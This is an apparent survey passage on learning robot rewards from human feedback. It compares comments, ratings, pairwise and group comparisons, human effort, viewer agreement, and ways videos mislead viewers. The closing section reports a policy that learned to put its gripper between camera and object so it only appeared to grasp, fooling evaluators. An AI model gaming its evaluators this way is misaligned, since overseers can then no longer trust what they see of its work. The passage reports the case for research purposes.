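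Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, hired people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to watch a simulated robot arm and say what it should do differently. One viewer wrote: "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." ROSETTA turns a comment like this into code in three stages:

1. A language model looks at images and data from the rollout, along with earlier comments, and rewrites the comment as an explicit request. It has to work out what "it" refers to and which earlier requests still apply.
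2. The model plans the reward as a series of separate outcomes.
3. Another language model writes the code and checks it against a list of common mistakes.

The viewer's complaint about speed became these three lines:

```
speed = norm(st[:, 7:10])
over = speed > 0.02
rew -= 0.5 * over
```

The first line calculates a speed from three numbers in the simulator's data. The second checks whether the speed is above the limit of 0.02, and the third subtracts a fixed 0.5 from the reward at every step where it is. ROSETTA instructs the language model to use a fixed limit because the robot could learn to stop moving altogether if the penalty kept shrinking as it slowed down.

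The viewer never mentioned 0.02 or 0.5. A comment like this specifies which quality to change and in which direction, but the language model has to estimate the amount. The viewer can judge that estimate only by watching the next video. ROSETTA therefore trains up to three versions of the reward code and lets the viewer choose the best result, so its results depend on choices between videos as well as on comments.

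The language model can also misinterpret the request. When a viewer suggested that the robot could "just rotate the ball", the code multiplied the ball's spin by its speed in one direction, so the reward for spinning the ball in place would have been zero. In a sequence with a very similar comment, the robot pushed the ball along while rotating it, and the viewer gave the change a neutral 50 out of 100. The viewer then explained that the ball should spin in place, and rated the next result 100.

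The researchers collected 116 comments in 35 sequences. Viewers were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of the comments, and the policies succeeded in 87% of their rollouts on average. The generated code defines success, so this success rate can be high even if the language model did not act on the comment. In some cases, the model had barely changed the old program, and the policy succeeded at the old task.

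ROSETTA satisfied viewers more often than Eureka and Text2Reward when comments changed the task, but the three systems performed similarly when comments only corrected how the robot did the same task. Eureka and Text2Reward were designed for several rounds of comments about a fixed goal, but the test gave each system only one round per comment. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the systems adapt to a new request than of how well Eureka and Text2Reward work in their intended use.

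Errors can also carry over from one program to the next. In one sequence, the code set the target for picking up an apple 0.1 units too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The language model copied the error into the next program, and this time the robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough. Both the success rate and the viewer's satisfaction were zero.

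The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that reward code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour when the available variables leave out something important. If a viewer says that a robot looks nervous, the language model translating the comment into code has to find a substitute that the program can measure, such as jerky joint movements. A more detailed comment doesn't necessarily solve this. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that what matters is how precisely the words can be matched to things the software can observe or do.

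### From a comment to labelled moments

A comment can also train a reward model directly. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' method, a language model reads the comment, a record of the agent's path and a list of nearby landmarks, then labels particular squares as good or bad. For example, one participant wrote that the first two steps were correct and that the agent should go above the clock. The language model could label as good the first two squares and the square above the clock, which the agent had not visited.

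The reward model starts by giving every square a 50% chance of being on the path. One good label raises this to 75%, and one bad label lowers it to 25%. The agent then takes the path with the highest expected total reward, and the participant comments on that path.

The researchers tested this with 26 people, who could see the correct path. Each run had four rounds of feedback. In some runs, people compared two paths instead of writing comments. In others, they wrote comments after reading short instructions to describe good and bad places and not to refer to earlier attempts, directions of movement or the path that only they could see.

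With the guide, one comment reduced the number of wrong steps by 42%, more than exact feedback on every square the agent had visited. The exact feedback contained no information about squares the agent had never reached. After four comments, about a third of the original error remained, and the agent found the exact path in 25.5% of runs. With comparisons, significantly more errors remained, and the agent never found the exact path.

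The zero for comparisons is not surprising, because four choices between two paths can distinguish at most 16 outcomes, while ten moves, each either right or up, allow up to 1,024 sequences. The difference in average error is better evidence that comments helped. However, the experiment held the number of answers constant, and writing a comment of about 17 words takes longer than choosing between two paths.

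Comments from people who hadn't read the guide worked no better than comparisons. They wrote things like "follow the gray path", which was useless to a language model that had no information about where the path was. Their comments were about as long as those of people who had read the guide, so the guide helped by changing what people wrote, not how much. It also made the task more like labelling squares, which is less natural than ordinary criticism.

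The result also depends on the language model that interprets the comments. The researchers gave the same comments to several models and measured how often the agent found the exact path:

| Language model | With the guide | Without the guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| o1 | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| Sonar-reasoning | 31.4% | 4.4% |

Using a better model roughly tripled the success rate for comments written with the guide, without any extra work from the viewers. It helped much less with comments written without the guide, because a better model can't recover information that is missing from both the comment and the prompt. When five models labelled the same comments, 84% of the labels on which all five agreed were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one model gave. Agreement between models could help filter out misunderstandings.

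Two further tests gave agents either ten comments on videos or ten pairwise comparisons. A simulated two-jointed arm increased its reward by 40% with the comments, but with the comparisons it initially kept repeating the same movement while fully bent. In the other test, an agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front face showed an orange X. It succeeded with the comments but made no meaningful progress with the comparisons. An agent trained on a programmed reward, which gave points for each correct orange square, got stuck with three of the five squares right. The commenter could respond to the particular mistake, for instance by pointing out that the top right corner should be orange, not red.

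### Adding a reason to a choice

Viewers don't have to give up comparisons to explain themselves. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lets them choose between two recordings and add an optional reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model with fixed parameters turns the reason into a list of numbers. It does the same with the description of the task, and the reward for a recording depends on how closely the recording's own list matches the task's:

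$$\text{reward} = \phi(\text{recording}) \cdot \theta(\text{task})$$

The dot means that the software multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results. Only the network that produces the recording's list has to learn from the viewer's answers.

A viewer's reason for a choice can replace further questions, as in the example of the delivery robot that bumped into a chair in the short corridor. The viewer's choice fitted a penalty for bumps and a bonus for the long corridor equally well. Suppose a viewer who disliked the bump would mention collisions 80% of the time, while one who liked the long corridor would mention them 5% of the time. A reason that mentions collisions then favours the bump penalty by a factor of 16. A comparison between a bump and a clean pass favours it by a factor of only 1.9, so more than four comparisons would be needed to provide the same evidence. A reason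 replaces fewer comparisons if people often give reasons that did not decide their choice.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) turns a comment on a single recording into a comparison. For example, if the viewer asks the robot to stay further from the chairs, the software adds a vector for the comment to the vector for the recording. The sum represents the recording with that change made, and the reward model learns to rate this changed version above the original.

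The method also learns from what the viewer did not ask for. A viewer who asked for more distance from the chairs, for example, could have asked for the robot to move faster but did not. The software draws other comments from a prepared collection and treats the requested change as better than the changes they describe. With five alternatives, one comment provides six comparisons, although they are far from independent. The method assumes that people ask for the change they want most. If a viewer mentioned only the latest problem, or the easiest one to describe, the reward model would be trained on the wrong preferences.

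### Choosing an answer for the judgement

A score is the easiest way to report success, because "the robot finished the task" means the same thing for every video. A comparison between two failures still produces a winner, and someone writing a comment may praise a good attempt without saying whether it worked. A score is less useful while the robot always fails, since every video then gets the same score. A progress curve can still distinguish a robot that grasped a block from one that never touched it.

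Viewers often need a comparison or a comment to express a preference about style, which can matter more to them than success. In the ROSETTA study, viewers chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. One viewer had asked the robot to push a ball to a place next to a bin. The most successful policies picked the ball up and put it there, but the viewer preferred one that pushed gently and failed.

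Marks can identify the moment of danger, and comments can state a rule that also covers places the robot has not visited, such as "Do not go below the sofa". But Abramson and colleagues' method gives every mark the same weight, so a scraped chair counts as much as a collision with a person. A designer who uses marks for safety would need to ask how serious each mistake was.

Timing is more difficult because a reward cannot always depend on when something happened, even if that is known. Srivastava and colleagues told viewers not to ask for behaviour that depended on earlier events, such as pausing above a ball and then continuing down. ROSETTA's reward code had little or no access to the past, so it could not detect whether the robot had already paused. The most successful robots stopped above the ball and stayed there. The reward model in Abramson and colleagues' system takes in the whole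 recording up to the current moment, so it is better suited to such requests.

Only a comment can directly explain a failure. In another ROSETTA sequence, a robot kept lifting a ball above a bin without releasing it. The viewer asked it to let go, then to put the ball in the corner of the bin, but neither request helped. In a third comment, the viewer told the robot to stop trying to release the ball from above and to put it straight down into the corner. After training on the new reward code, the robot moved the ball to the corner.

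## Time, effort and agreement across query formats

The robot in ROSETTA moved its ball to the corner only after the viewer had written three comments and software had trained new policies for each one. Counting only the comments would miss most of the time and effort this took. A more informative experiment gives the same people equal time with two query formats and then compares what the robots learn. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise comparisons in this way, and *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of clips with pairs.

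### Rating one clip or comparing two

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order with a ten-minute break between. All clips lasted one to two seconds. Seven people taught the two-legged Half-Cheetah to run, seven worked with a swimming robot, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip.

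Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. In Half-Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. But each comparison covers two clips, so participants judged 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating.

To learn from the ratings, the software adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets boundaries between the rating classes to match the viewer's habits. If a viewer called 30 of 100 clips good, the boundary lies halfway between the 70th and 71st totals, counting from the lowest. For a clip with rescaled total $R$, the predicted probability that the viewer chooses class $i$, which lies between the boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, is

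$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

The constant $k$ reflects how reliably the viewer rates. With only two classes and one boundary $B$ between them, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(R-B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the boundary in place of the second clip. A good-or-bad rating therefore compares the clip with a standard in the viewer's mind. With $k = 10$ and a boundary at 0.5, a clip with a total of 0.7 has an 88% chance of being called good.

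The faster answers didn't clearly produce better policies. Averaged over all participants, ratings did about as well as comparisons for Half-Cheetah, and as well or better overall. One Half-Cheetah session with ratings ended with a reward below −10, while most other sessions ended above 20. White and colleagues found that ratings consistently did better among the three best participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because it selects people by their results. The backflip had no programmed reward, so the researchers watched the best policies from each format and thought the one learned from ratings was closer to what they wanted.

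Participants found comparing more demanding than rating, and comparing left them more insecure and discouraged. They also thought they had performed better when rating. Even so, they liked the two formats equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The study may have underestimated how well ratings can work, because it allowed only two classes. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated Half-Cheetah clips using between two and eight classes, with three runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. A choice between two classes yields at most 1 bit of information, the same as a comparison, and it yields less when most clips belong in one class, as they may early in training.

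In tests with synthetic labels, the best number of rating classes depended on the task. Ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons for a walking robot. For a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons, and ratings with more classes did worse. The program that supplied the ratings used evenly spaced boundaries between classes, which the researchers suspect was a poor choice for the four-legged robot.

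*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) lets people choose how many classes to use. Its method, R4, needs no class boundaries. R4 draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their classes. If the clips from classes 0, 1 and 2 get ranks 1, 0 and 2, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the loss is 2/3. Training reduces this loss by swapping the order of the first two clips. R4 lets clips in the same class have different totals, whereas the earlier formula pulls them all towards the middle of the class.

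Eight people used this method to rate fixed sets of clips, choosing between 4 and 12 classes and giving 100 ratings per task. On both tasks, R4 learned faster from these ratings than White and colleagues' method, and its policies scored higher. Simulated ratings gave only slightly better results than the human ones.

Nobody in this study compared pairs of clips, so its evidence against pairwise methods comes entirely from synthetic labels. In those tests, R4 reached significantly higher final scores than three pairwise methods and the earlier rating method in four of six tasks. Every method received the same number of answers, but Kharyal and colleagues point out that a person would have had to assess twice as many clips to give the pairwise answers. They also cite a review of pairwise learning methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods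 with people other than themselves.

Other formats lie between a rating and a plain comparison. Wilde et al. asked people how strongly they preferred one recording to another, and Kharyal et al. report that these graded answers worked better than plain comparisons.

### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues gave viewers an overview of all the clips in a round. Software measures how similar the movements are and puts similar clips on the same branch of a circular chart. The viewer can click a branch to select a group, move clips between groups, and then decide which of two groups is closer to the desired behaviour. Lines in the chart show which clips the viewer has already compared and which comparisons the software suggests.

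The software turns each answer into pairs. For groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, it records as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, so that every clip appears at least once. A comparison between two groups of four adds four preferences to the training data. An earlier system called CLRVis recorded every possible pair, which would give 16 in this example. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this too, but the resulting policies often stopped improving at mediocre behaviour.

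Ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year tested the group interface. After 30 minutes of training, each participant taught the Hopper robot to move to the right twice, once with the group interface and once with ordinary pairwise comparisons. Half of them used the group interface first. Each session had seven three-minute rounds, or 21 minutes of answering, with about two minutes of retraining after each round.

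| Result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the programmed reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |
| Participants whose policy was better with this tool | 3 | 7 |

Nine of the ten participants produced more preferences with groups. If the two tools were equally fast, at least nine of ten participants would do so in only about one in 90 studies. The evidence that groups lead to better policies is much weaker. By chance alone, groups would produce the better policy for at least seven of ten participants in about one in six studies, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance for the difference in reward.

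The 86.7% is also too high as a measure of how much more participants told the software, because one answer about two groups counts as several preferences. A viewer who accepts two suggested groups of four and picks the better one gives at most 1 bit of information, although the software records four preferences. A viewer who sorts eight clips into a good group of four and a bad group of four gives up to 6.1 bits, because there are 70 ways to sort them. Participants accepted the software's suggestions about two-thirds of the time, as the researchers had asked them to.

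The widely quoted gain of 69.34% in policy performance comes from simulated viewers, not from the ten experts. Across six tasks, the researchers compared three simulated viewers:

- One compared pairs that the software chose.
- One compared groups that the software chose.
- One chose its own groups, covering the range from bad to good behaviour evenly.

The viewer that chose its own groups scored 69.34% higher than the one that compared pairs, and supplied an average of 690 preferences compared with 400. The viewer that used the groups chosen by the software supplied 1,209.

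When the researchers limited all three to the same number of preferences, the average scores on a common scale were 0.92 for self-chosen groups, 0.58 for pairs and about 0 for the software's groups. Self-chosen groups were no longer significantly better than pairs, and the software's groups were significantly worse. A preference taken from a group therefore seems less useful than one taken from a pair, unless the viewer picks the groups well. The simulated viewer could pick well because it knew the true reward of every clip, but a person has to find suitable groups by watching.

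The researchers also used the interface themselves to teach behaviours that had no programmed reward. Half-Cheetah learned to stand up from 601 preferences in about 35 minutes, a two-legged walker learned the splits from 616 in 40 minutes, and Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 in 34 minutes. These rates of 15 to 30 preferences a minute are well above the 8.7 comparisons a minute that White and colleagues measured, but the people giving the preferences had designed the interface.

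The ten experts rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but ordinary pairs as easier to use. Several called comparing pairs repetitive or complained that it gave them no control. However, the participant who trained the best robot found pairs "less cognitively demanding", and another thought three simple options were more efficient than a detailed chart.

Novices found comparing harder than rating, and experts found groups harder than pairs. Effort may therefore grow with the number of clips a viewer must keep in mind at once, although the two studies used different people and tasks. All of these experiments used short segments of behaviour, and none of the participants also judged whole-policy videos, so the time and effort needed for clips and for policy videos have to be estimated from separate studies.

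### What the number of answers leaves out

Researchers often measure human effort by the number of queries, but they count queries in different ways. Suppose a viewer thinks four of eight clips are good and the other four are bad. Rating the clips one at a time takes eight answers, which imply 16 comparisons between a good clip and a bad one. Choosing between the two groups takes one answer. Kompatscher and colleagues would record that answer as four preferences, while CLRVis would record it as 16. Yu and colleagues count 49 queries for ICPL, but these come from six decisions.

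The time per query also varies. Christiano and colleagues' 700 comparisons for a robot task took about 4 seconds each, or about 47 minutes in total. At the pace of White and colleagues' novices, the same 700 comparisons would take 80 minutes.

Each comparison in Hazra and colleagues' REvolve involves about 70 seconds of footage. The 200 comparisons in one generation add up to 3.9 hours, and the 1,400 in seven generations add up to 27 hours. Playing both videos side by side would reduce the total to about 14 hours. The 5,500 comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments still took less time, at most 5 hours.

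| System | What people judged | Answers | Time spent judging | Computing and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Pairs of short clips | 700 | About 47 minutes* | Training continues while people answer |
| White and colleagues, ratings | Single short clips | About 420* | 30 minutes | Training continues during and after the session |
| White and colleagues, comparisons | Pairs of short clips | About 260* | 30 minutes | Training continues during and after the session |
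| Kompatscher and colleagues | Groups of clips | Not comparable | 21 minutes | About 14 minutes of retraining* |
| Yu and colleagues | Six policy videos at a time | 5 picks and a final choice | About 20 minutes† | Under a day on one machine, with waits of several hours |
| Hazra and colleagues, humanoid or hand | Pairs of policy videos | 1,400 | 14 to 27 hours* | 16 GPUs for 7 days* |
| Hazra and colleagues, driving | Pairs of policy videos | 1,400 | 14 to 27 hours* | 16 GPUs for about 15 days* |

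*Calculated from published rates, counts or durations. †Assumes 35 seconds per video, as in REvolve, and a second look at the five winners.

The table can't be used to rank the formats, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the systems start with different amounts of knowledge. It does show that training takes much more time than giving feedback. Training one generation in REvolve took 16 graphics processors (GPUs) about 24 hours in the humanoid and hand tasks and 50 hours in the driving task. That makes 384 or 800 GPU-hours per generation, or roughly 100 to 200 GPU-hours for each hour of footage. Halving the number of comparisons would save people about two hours per generation, but REvolve would still have to train 16 policies.

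The formats also differ in how long people wait between rounds of feedback. In the pairwise loop, a person can answer hundreds of questions in one sitting while the policy trains. In ICPL, the viewer needs only a few minutes per round but has to wait several hours for the next set of videos. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training one agent continuously while its reward function changes. REvolve's evaluators would have to come back after one or two days for each generation. Ten people can share the work, which leaves each of them with about 23 minutes of footage.

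Hazra and colleagues estimate how much human data REvolve saves by comparing its 1,400 judgements with the 650,000 clips in Kinetics, a dataset for training neural networks to recognise human actions in videos. They reason that a reward model would need a similarly large network and dataset because it takes in a video and outputs a score.

The comparison overstates the saving, because a reward model doesn't have to recognise hundreds of different human activities. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks took only 700 comparisons each. Their Atari experiments, which took 5,500, are probably a closer match for driving, where the car relies on camera images. REvolve may therefore need fewer answers than a reward model for some tasks, but there is no evidence that the difference is close to a factor of several hundred. It also doesn't necessarily save people time.

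A fairer measure would be the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, reported with the computation used and the delay between answers. White and colleagues and Kompatscher and colleagues came close by fixing the human time and measuring the resulting policies. But their figures leave out preparation time, which matters when sessions are short. Kompatscher and colleagues' participants trained for 30 minutes before answering for 21.

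### Agreement between viewers

Error rates are easier to measure than agreement because they require only one viewer and a known reward function, but they don't show how often two viewers would give the same answer. Suppose two people each contradict the reward on 12.8% of pairs, the rate for ordinary comparisons in Kompatscher and colleagues' study. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 78% of pairs (0.872² + 0.128²). If all their mistakes come from guessing on the same pairs, which are too similar to rank, they agree on 87%. If their mistakes come from applying the same rule, which differs from the reward, they agree on every pair.

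Measuring agreement requires showing the same clips to several people. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, participants saw clips from the robots they were training themselves, which makes it difficult to compare their answers. The study's error rates therefore don't show whether people agree more about groups than about pairs.

People who agree about which behaviour is better can still give different ratings. Kharyal and colleagues' participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. Cabi and colleagues' annotators likewise differed in the height of their progress curves. Kharyal and colleagues avoided the problem by training separate reward models for each participant. A system that pools ratings from many people must first work out whether one person's 5 means the same as another's 8.

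Comparisons are easier to pool because evaluators don't have to share a scale. Hazra and colleagues combined the choices of ten evaluators into one set of Elo ratings. Evaluators can still disagree, however. If half prefer a fast driver and half a cautious one, the two policies will have similar ratings, just as they would if everyone found them equally good.

Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study also often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed rewards. The researchers take this as a sign that people notice qualities the reward leaves out. The participants could also have rated inconsistently, and with one rating per clip, we can't tell which explanation is right. If several people rated the same clip unusually low, a shared preference would be the better explanation.

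### Consistency, workload and fatigue

A viewer's standard can change during a session, especially while the robot is improving. Under the two-class formula with $k = 10$, a clip whose total is 0.6 has a 73% chance of being called good if the viewer's boundary is at 0.5. If the viewer becomes stricter and the boundary rises to 0.7, the chance falls to 27%. The shift would not affect a comparison between this clip and a worse one, because the comparison doesn't depend on the boundary.

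Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons over direct scores because evaluators who gave scores would have to adjust their scale as the policies improved from one generation to the next. They also had evaluators compare new policies with old ones, and updated all the ratings at the end of each generation. Kharyal and colleagues instead let the scale change. In their simulated experiments, several classes that separate kinds of bad behaviour early in training later merge into one, while new classes appear at the top.

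Comparisons can also be inconsistent. A viewer might judge early clips by whether the robot stays upright and later ones by how fast it runs. Showing some pairs a second time, with left and right swapped, would reveal how often people change their minds or favour one side of the screen. White and colleagues had the same people use both ratings and comparisons, but they did not measure this kind of consistency and list it as future work. Their experiment therefore does not show which format is more stable over time.

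Kharyal and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who rated clips reported an average workload of 2.05. They felt little time pressure (1.71) and little insecurity (1.29), but rated their own success at only 4.86. These results suggest that rating clips is manageable, but they can't show that it is easier than comparing clips, because the study had no group that made comparisons and workload scores are hard to compare across studies.

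The choice of recordings also affects workload. In a user study in *CRED* (2026), people chose between robot trajectories that software had selected by three methods. The question was always the same, but median workload was 1.83, 2.33 or 2.67, depending on the method. A difference of this size between two formats in separate studies could therefore come from the recordings alone.

Fatigue could change the results for longer sessions. White and colleagues' participants worked for 30 minutes per format, and Kompatscher and colleagues' had a break every three minutes. Both studies report averages over the whole session, which don't show whether people became slower or less accurate as they worked. Rating might stay faster than comparison over the several hours that an Atari experiment takes, or raters might lose attention sooner because they have no second clip to compare with. Testing this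 would require tracking the same people's speed and errors over hours of work, with each format on a different day.

### Watching a video or the robot itself

White et al., Kharyal et al. and Kompatscher et al. all used simulated robots, which people can watch only on a screen. Luu et al. and Cabi et al. trained physical arms, but people judged recordings of them. These results therefore don't show whether someone standing next to a physical robot would judge it the same way.

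Feedback may differ between people who watch a robot in person and people who watch a recording. Someone in the room can hear the motors, walk around to see a grasp from another side and notice how close the arm comes to their hand. A recording lets the viewer pause, replay a moment and see two attempts side by side. With only one robot, a live viewer would have to remember the first attempt while watching the second, which could make comparisons harder but would affect ratings less.

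A direct test would have one group watch each run in person and another watch a recording of it, with both groups answering the same question. People watching under the same conditions also disagree, so some differences would appear even if the medium had no effect. The researchers would therefore need to measure agreement within each group before comparing the groups.

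## Cases in which the video misled the viewer

Viewers can all agree and still be wrong. If each viewer has an independent 30% chance of picking the worse of two robots, a majority of 25 viewers will pick it about 2% of the time. But if the camera makes the slower robot look faster, most of the 25 will probably make the same mistake, and asking more people will make the wrong answer look more certain. Researchers have reported several errors of this kind. In some, the video left something out, distorted it or ended too soon, and in one, the policy learned to exploit the video.

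### Quantities the camera does not record

One of the ICPL tasks requires a four-legged robot called Anymal to follow random commands. Yu and colleagues left this task out of their experiment with volunteers because people couldn't tell from the videos whether the robot was obeying. A video of the robot trotting smoothly to the left looks the same whether the command was to go left or right. Volunteers would probably have judged how well the robot walked instead, and the language model would have revised the reward code to match.

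Viewers also can't directly see torque, the turning force that a motor applies at a joint. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty on large torques from the standard benchmark tasks for simulated robots, which made the benchmark a fairer test of human feedback. Someone building a physical robot would still care about torque, because high torque wears out motors and drains batteries. If two clips show the same movement with different torques, viewers will call it a tie or choose at random, and collecting more such pairs would only teach the reward model that torque doesn't matter.

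Sometimes the video doesn't show the object the viewer has to judge. In a pendulum task, contractors were warned in their instructions that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen, and that they would often have to answer "can't tell". However, if one clip showed a pendulum that hadn't fallen and the pendulum in the other was out of view, they were to prefer the first. The software discards "can't tell" answers, so without this rule the reward model would have had no training data on off-screen positions, and its predictions for them would have been guesses.

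All of this affects clips and policy videos equally, since a longer recording doesn't make torque visible. A designer could display the missing quantity, for example with one arrow for the commanded direction and another for the actual one, or a bar that grows with torque. But software that can display a quantity can also add it to the reward without human feedback. A person is then needed only to weigh it against something harder to measure, such as how natural the walk looks. Yu and colleagues plan to explore combining partial measures with human preferences.

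If a designer uses comparisons to correct a rough reward, as in Cao and colleagues' method, viewers who can't see torque could cancel a torque penalty in that reward, because they would rate high-torque and low-torque clips equally. The designer could avoid this by adding the penalty after fitting the reward model.

On-screen numbers can also influence viewers, as they did in the delivery game, so a speed reading might distract people from how the robot runs. A reward model that learns from images could also learn to predict reward from the display instead of the behaviour. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven Atari games and the speedometer in Enduro. A designer who adds a display for viewers could leave it out of the reward model's input images.

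### Speed and direction in a flat picture

A video can also show the right quantity in a misleading way. In an ICPL search described by Yu and colleagues, a volunteer had to choose the fastest of six simulated humanoids without seeing their true scores:

| Policy | True score | Volunteer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | Rejected because it mostly spun around |
| 1 | 2.744 | Slower than the leaders |
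| 2 | 4.520 | Best |
| 3 | 0.192 | Rejected because it mostly spun around |
| 4 | 2.517 | Slower than the leaders |
| 5 | 5.937 | Slower than policy 2 |

The volunteer judged the four running robots by how quickly they left the frame. This worked for policies 1 and 4, but policies 2 and 5 ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the one with the lower score.

Movement across the picture is easier to see than movement towards or away from the camera. For example, a hypothetical robot running at 5 metres per second at 45 degrees to the picture would cross it at only about 3.5 metres per second, so it would look slower than one running straight across at 4. Yu and colleagues describe the actual difference in direction as minor, so it may not fully explain the mistake. They say differences in posture also make speed hard to estimate.

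More viewers might not have corrected the error, because they would have watched the same six videos. New rollouts would have helped if the robots ran in a different direction each time, but not if one policy always ran diagonally.

The policies that the volunteer chose still improved overall, scoring 4.521, 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983 over the five rounds. The policy chosen in the second round was better than the one the volunteer had wrongly rejected in the first. In the fourth round, the volunteer again picked the second-best policy, which scored 6.363, while the best scored 6.813. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, although the score fell in that round. The mistake did little harm at the time, because even the best policy of the fourth round was no better than the one chosen in the third.

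The search probably recovered because both of the volunteer's mistaken picks were second-best, and the volunteer easily rejected the robots that mostly spun around. The language model also had a task description specifying that the robot should run fast. But nobody repeated the search with the correct picks, which could have led to a higher final score.

Viewers of short clips could misjudge speed in the same way, and the consequences might be worse. If they consistently overrate robots that run across the picture, the reward model can learn to reward running in that direction, and the policy will learn to do it. This could not happen with some of the robots in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, such as Hopper and Half-Cheetah, because they move only in a vertical plane.

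A camera that follows each robot from the side would remove much of the distortion, and evenly spaced lines on the ground would let viewers count how far a robot had run. The ICPL tasks with robot hands already gave viewers something to count. In these tasks, the hand had to turn an object to match a target orientation displayed nearby. Viewers found it hard to judge how far the object was from the target, but a new target appeared each time the hand reached the current one, so they could judge performance by how often the target changed. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much this helped.

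### Too little footage and too much

In the Atari game Qbert, a character hops between blocks to change their colour, and must avoid enemies and the edge. Christiano and colleagues' policy never learned to beat the first level when trained on contractors' answers, but with synthetic labels it slowly came close to the results of training with the true reward. The researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to judge.

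The synthetic labels came from clips of the same length, so 1.7 seconds of play contained enough information for a program that knew the exact rewards. People may not have been able to see what earned those rewards. If so, having them compare more clips that were just as confusing would help little. But the result comes from a single run with human answers, and ordinary mistakes or disagreements between contractors could also explain it.

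A cut can also separate a mistake from its consequences. Contractors were instructed to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play, so the fatal move counts against the agent only if another clip includes it.

Longer clips are the obvious remedy. Christiano and colleagues found that people often compared longer clips of Atari games more easily than single frames, because the clips gave more context. But they don't report a Qbert run with clips longer than 1.7 seconds, so their suggested explanation is untested.

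Policy videos rarely lack context, but they can bury the important moment in minutes of routine behaviour. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that watching whole episodes can be burdensome and mostly uninformative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed summarising an agent's behaviour for people instead. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains, their algorithm selects situations in which the choice of action matters most. It calculates the importance of a situation $s$ as

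$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. On an empty road, for example, the best steering action might be worth 50 and the worst 49, which gives an importance of 1. Next to a cliff, the values might be 50 and −100, which gives 150.

The software monitors the agent as it runs and keeps a fixed number of situations for the summary. When a more important situation appears, it replaces the least important one. The summary also includes a few steps from before and after each situation. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so that near-identical moments at the cliff don't fill the video.

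*I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that these summaries have helped people understand what agents can do, but that they can fail when viewers compare agents. Two agents of very different quality may act alike in the most important situations, which makes their summaries look alike. This would be a serious weakness in ICPL, where the viewer has to choose between six policies.

The selection also depends on what the agent has learned. If its estimates don't reflect the danger of the cliff, the estimated gap between the best and worst actions there is small, and the software may leave the cliff out. In reward learning, these estimates come from the same reward function that the viewer is supposed to check, so an error in the reward can keep the behaviour it causes out of the video. The selected moments are unrepresentative by design, so viewers would also need ordinary rollouts to judge the agent's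 usual performance. The video also can't include a rare failure that didn't occur in the recorded runs.

### A policy that learned to look right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training favoured this misleading behaviour, whereas in the earlier cases the picture happened to mislead the viewer.

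A policy can learn such a trick without anyone programming it. Early in training, the gripper may end up between the camera and the object by chance, and viewers prefer the clip because it looks like a grasp. The reward model then gives this position a higher reward, so the policy moves the gripper there more often and more of the new clips show it. Each further comparison that viewers make from the same camera view reinforces the mistake.

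OpenAI added thick white lines to the video to help people judge depth, and reports that this dealt with the problem, but gives no figures. Adding a camera at the side would be another solution, because it would show any gap between the gripper and the object. The gripper could line up with the object in both views only if it was actually at the object. The gripper could still touch the object without holding it, so the video should also show whether the object rises with the gripper.

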